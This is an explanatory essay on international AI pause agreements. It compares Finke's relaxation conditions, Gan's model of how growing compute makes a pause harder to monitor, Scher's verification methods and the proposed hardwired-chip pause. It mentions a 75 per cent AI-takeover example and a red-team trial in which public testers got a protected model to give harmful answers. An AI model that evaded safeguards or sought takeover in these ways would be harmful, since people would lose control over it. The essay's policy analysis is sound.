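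### What earlier treaties say about ending

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for better models in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties includes criteria that would end it once met. They mostly set out how long they last and how a dissatisfied member can leave.

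Arms treaties with different time limits have had varied results. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to run for at least 14 years, after which any member could end it for everybody with two years' notice and no explanation. Japan gave that notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no time limit, but the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. The Non-Proliferation Treaty started with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

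These treaties may lack an end condition because their members seldom expected to want one. No country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in the hope of resuming germ warfare once it became safe. Most people who propose an AI pause do want the technology eventually, so they need a clause specifying when the pause would end, which arms control treaties never had to develop.

The nearest precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke would instead restrict AI first and then work out the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

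### Four tests for a condition

Finke assumes a compute limit like the one in the draft treaty, which governments could raise in steps. A relaxation condition is a trigger for raising it. Finke proposes four tests:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only when the danger has really been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or somebody tries to keep the pause going.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that it has been met, from evidence they all trust.
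- **Sovereignty:** whether it leaves governments enough freedom to change their minds. Without that freedom they may cheat or refuse to sign.
- **Precedent:** whether something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The candidates' ratings follow.

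| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
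| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only candidate rated highly for accuracy, but somebody has to measure it. Governments could appoint a council of experts and ask it whether ending the pause would make human extinction substantially more likely over, say, 25 years. They might then reject the council's answer because they weigh the risks differently or are more or less cautious.

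The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems. This is easier to check, but a solution can look better than it is. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers in ten test cases. None succeeded in all ten. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first trial would have done so too early.

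If ending the pause depended on a low incident count, anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause a few more incidents. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A low count under the restrictions would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

Finke recommends a five-year pause that combines several of these conditions. During the pause, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the member countries would then have to accept them. If the countries could not agree, they could extend the pause for two years or end it.

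Unlike the draft treaty's pause, this one would end after five years unless members agreed to extend it. A country that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the pause to end. Finke notes that companies could also spend the five years preparing for that date. One suggested variation would let a chosen group of members approve the conditions, which would stop a single country from blocking them but give the other members less reason to join.

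Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but one company has finished a frontier facility in about four. With the 12 months' notice in the draft treaty, members could still be bound eight months after the outsider's data centre opened.

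Four months' notice is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke's scenario also leaves out the risk that a leading AI power could itself withdraw, giving the others only four months' warning. They could give notice the next day, but a country that had prepared in secret would start well ahead of them. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

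### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Both proposals treat the length of a pause as a choice for governments, but it may also have a physical limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a pause begins, a secret project would need 24 months to reach the frontier where everyone else has stopped. Chips keep improving and accumulating, so the time needed halves every nine months. It falls to 12 months after nine months of the pause, 6 months after 18, 3 months after 27, and 1.5 months after 36.

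The pause is safe only while the other side can detect a project that violates it and respond before the project succeeds. If detection and response take six months, the pause is safe for a year and a half. Cutting that time to three months extends the safe period by only nine months.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this idea into a model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Total computing power *K* grows during the pause as it did before:

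*K*(*t*) = *K*₀*e*^(*gt*)

Gan sets *g* so that computing power doubles every six months. Returns to research diminish, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

The follower progresses partly through its own research, at speed *a*, and partly by picking up ideas from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. If the leader halts and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

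*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

Catching up takes longer than the original lead because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. A follower that is six months behind and gets four fifths of its speed from copying needs about 12 months.

In an agreed pause neither country advances, so the gap between them stays the same. But *a* keeps growing, because it depends on computing power that the follower could turn to research at any time. A secret effort that begins later therefore catches up faster. The pause is safe only if the time needed to detect the effort and restart is shorter than *T*, or if the pause is due to end before then.

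Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1 if the other does and restarts. So cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent.

Suppose monitoring detects an active breach at an average rate of *m* times a month, and a response is timely if detection comes within *w* months. The chance of catching the breach in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* cannot exceed 0.056. Together, these limits require *w* to be at least 6.9 months. In the table, *w* equals the follower's catch-up time because Gan assumes the leader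 can restart immediately.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, even though no country has cheated and the leader is as far ahead as when the pause began. By month 24, each country would be better off racing, which has a payoff of 1, than paying for the monitoring.

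### How much weight the date can bear

Gan notes that the payoffs are invented, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing what would make the date earlier or later.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
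| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Several of the assumptions are generous. Deterrence in the model means only that a country expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, a risk to their security that few governments would accept. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even on the first day.

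The main example also has a weak follower, whose own research equals what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce. Parrack estimates that China has about 11 per cent as much computing power as the United States. If China is also six months behind, Gan's results for stronger followers put the last workable date between month 2.5 and month 8. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

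The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover in a full-speed race as an example. If governments believed the risk was that high, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The rival would know this, so monitoring would not deter it. In Gan's model, safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, which makes the threat more believable. The agreement holds only from about month 6 to month 10.

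On the other hand, the model may exaggerate what a cheater gains, because it counts passing the frozen frontier as a decisive victory. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage first. The model also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cheating less attractive.

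Even on a generous reading, a pause could not last nearly as long as its supporters want. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart five years later. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might not be enough and want governments to prepare for one lasting decades.

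### Slowing the clock

Better monitoring is the cheapest way to prolong the pause. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months, and each month cut from the time needed to restart adds about four. Inspectors could also be required to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on. A promise to detect it within ten months would be adequate at the start but too slow a year later, when catching up takes 8.6 months.

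Better algorithms also shorten the time a pause could last, and monitoring chips does not reveal what researchers are thinking about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to check that a ban on research is working, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, interviews with researchers, AI systems that review a company's code, and sting operations.

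Small experiments are the hardest to find. About half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect. The people who can advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that intelligence agencies could notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project.

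A ban would also work partly by discouraging people from trying. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. A threefold annual improvement erodes the compute limit in four years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, that would take at least 40 years. This is probably too optimistic, because cutting research effort by 90 per cent usually slows progress by less than that. The estimate also assumes that people do the research. AI systems that could do it would be easy to copy and hard to find, so a pause that began after companies had automated their research would be much harder to police.

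The hardwired pause goes further by changing the chips. A group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, proposed it in October. Weinberg (2026) quotes their summary in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models, and governments would gradually retire most or all of the existing ones. Replacement chips would run approved models quickly and cheaply but would be of little practical use for training new ones, even if stolen.

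The group concluded that a pause of at least ten years would be feasible if world leaders wanted one and needed only to be sure that others were complying. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and an evader would need a large share of the world's computing power for months or years to advance the frontier of AI much, unless somebody found a radically better method.

This remedy addresses the reason the response time shrinks in Gan's model, which is that the computing power available for research keeps growing. If that growth stopped, the response time would stop shrinking, and it would lengthen as governments retired old chips. Better monitoring only helps a government keep up as the response time shrinks.

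A hardwired pause has its own drawbacks. The transition would take time, and old chips would be most valuable to a cheater just as they became scarce. Gan's agreement depends on the threat to restart, but a country that had scrapped its training chips could not restart for a long time, so it would need another response to a breach, such as sanctions or sabotage. The new chips also would not remove the danger from models that already exist. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, and that nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. If a model that could automate AI research existed before the pause, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

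### Whether anyone would lift it

The easier a pause is to sustain, the more reason people have to fear that it will be permanent. While it lasted, people would go without the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines. Finke warns that somebody might work to keep an agreement in place after safe development had become possible. A country that was behind might want to prolong a freeze that stopped its rival from pulling further ahead. Inspectors' jobs would depend on the agreement, and officials asked to declare AI safe would fear being blamed if they were wrong.

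Supporters reply that they want the benefits too. Semafor described Plan A as a temporary pause and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, as saying, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The draft treaty keeps existing models and specialised AI available, so people would give up less by waiting. Its supporters add that pausing for too long is a less serious mistake than releasing an uncontrollable superintelligence, because governments can still end the pause but nobody may be able to undo the release.

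Good intentions are a weak safeguard if one country can block the exit. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could keep the pause in place for any reason, and a country that left would lose its chips. The objection is therefore strong against that design but much weaker against Finke's, in which the pause ends unless the members agree to something else. The greater danger there is that the pause ends too early because one country no longer wants it.

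Governments could raise the limit in steps, for instance by allowing training runs three times as large, watching the results for a year and then deciding again. A mistake in either direction would then do less harm than one made in a single choice between a full stop and a full restart. Governments could also tie each step to an estimate of risk. For regulation within the United States, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies proceed as long as outside assessors put the chance of catastrophe below a set level, perhaps 1 per cent a month, and tightening or loosening that level according to what China does. The group expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates, so much would depend on who chose the assessors and who could dismiss them.
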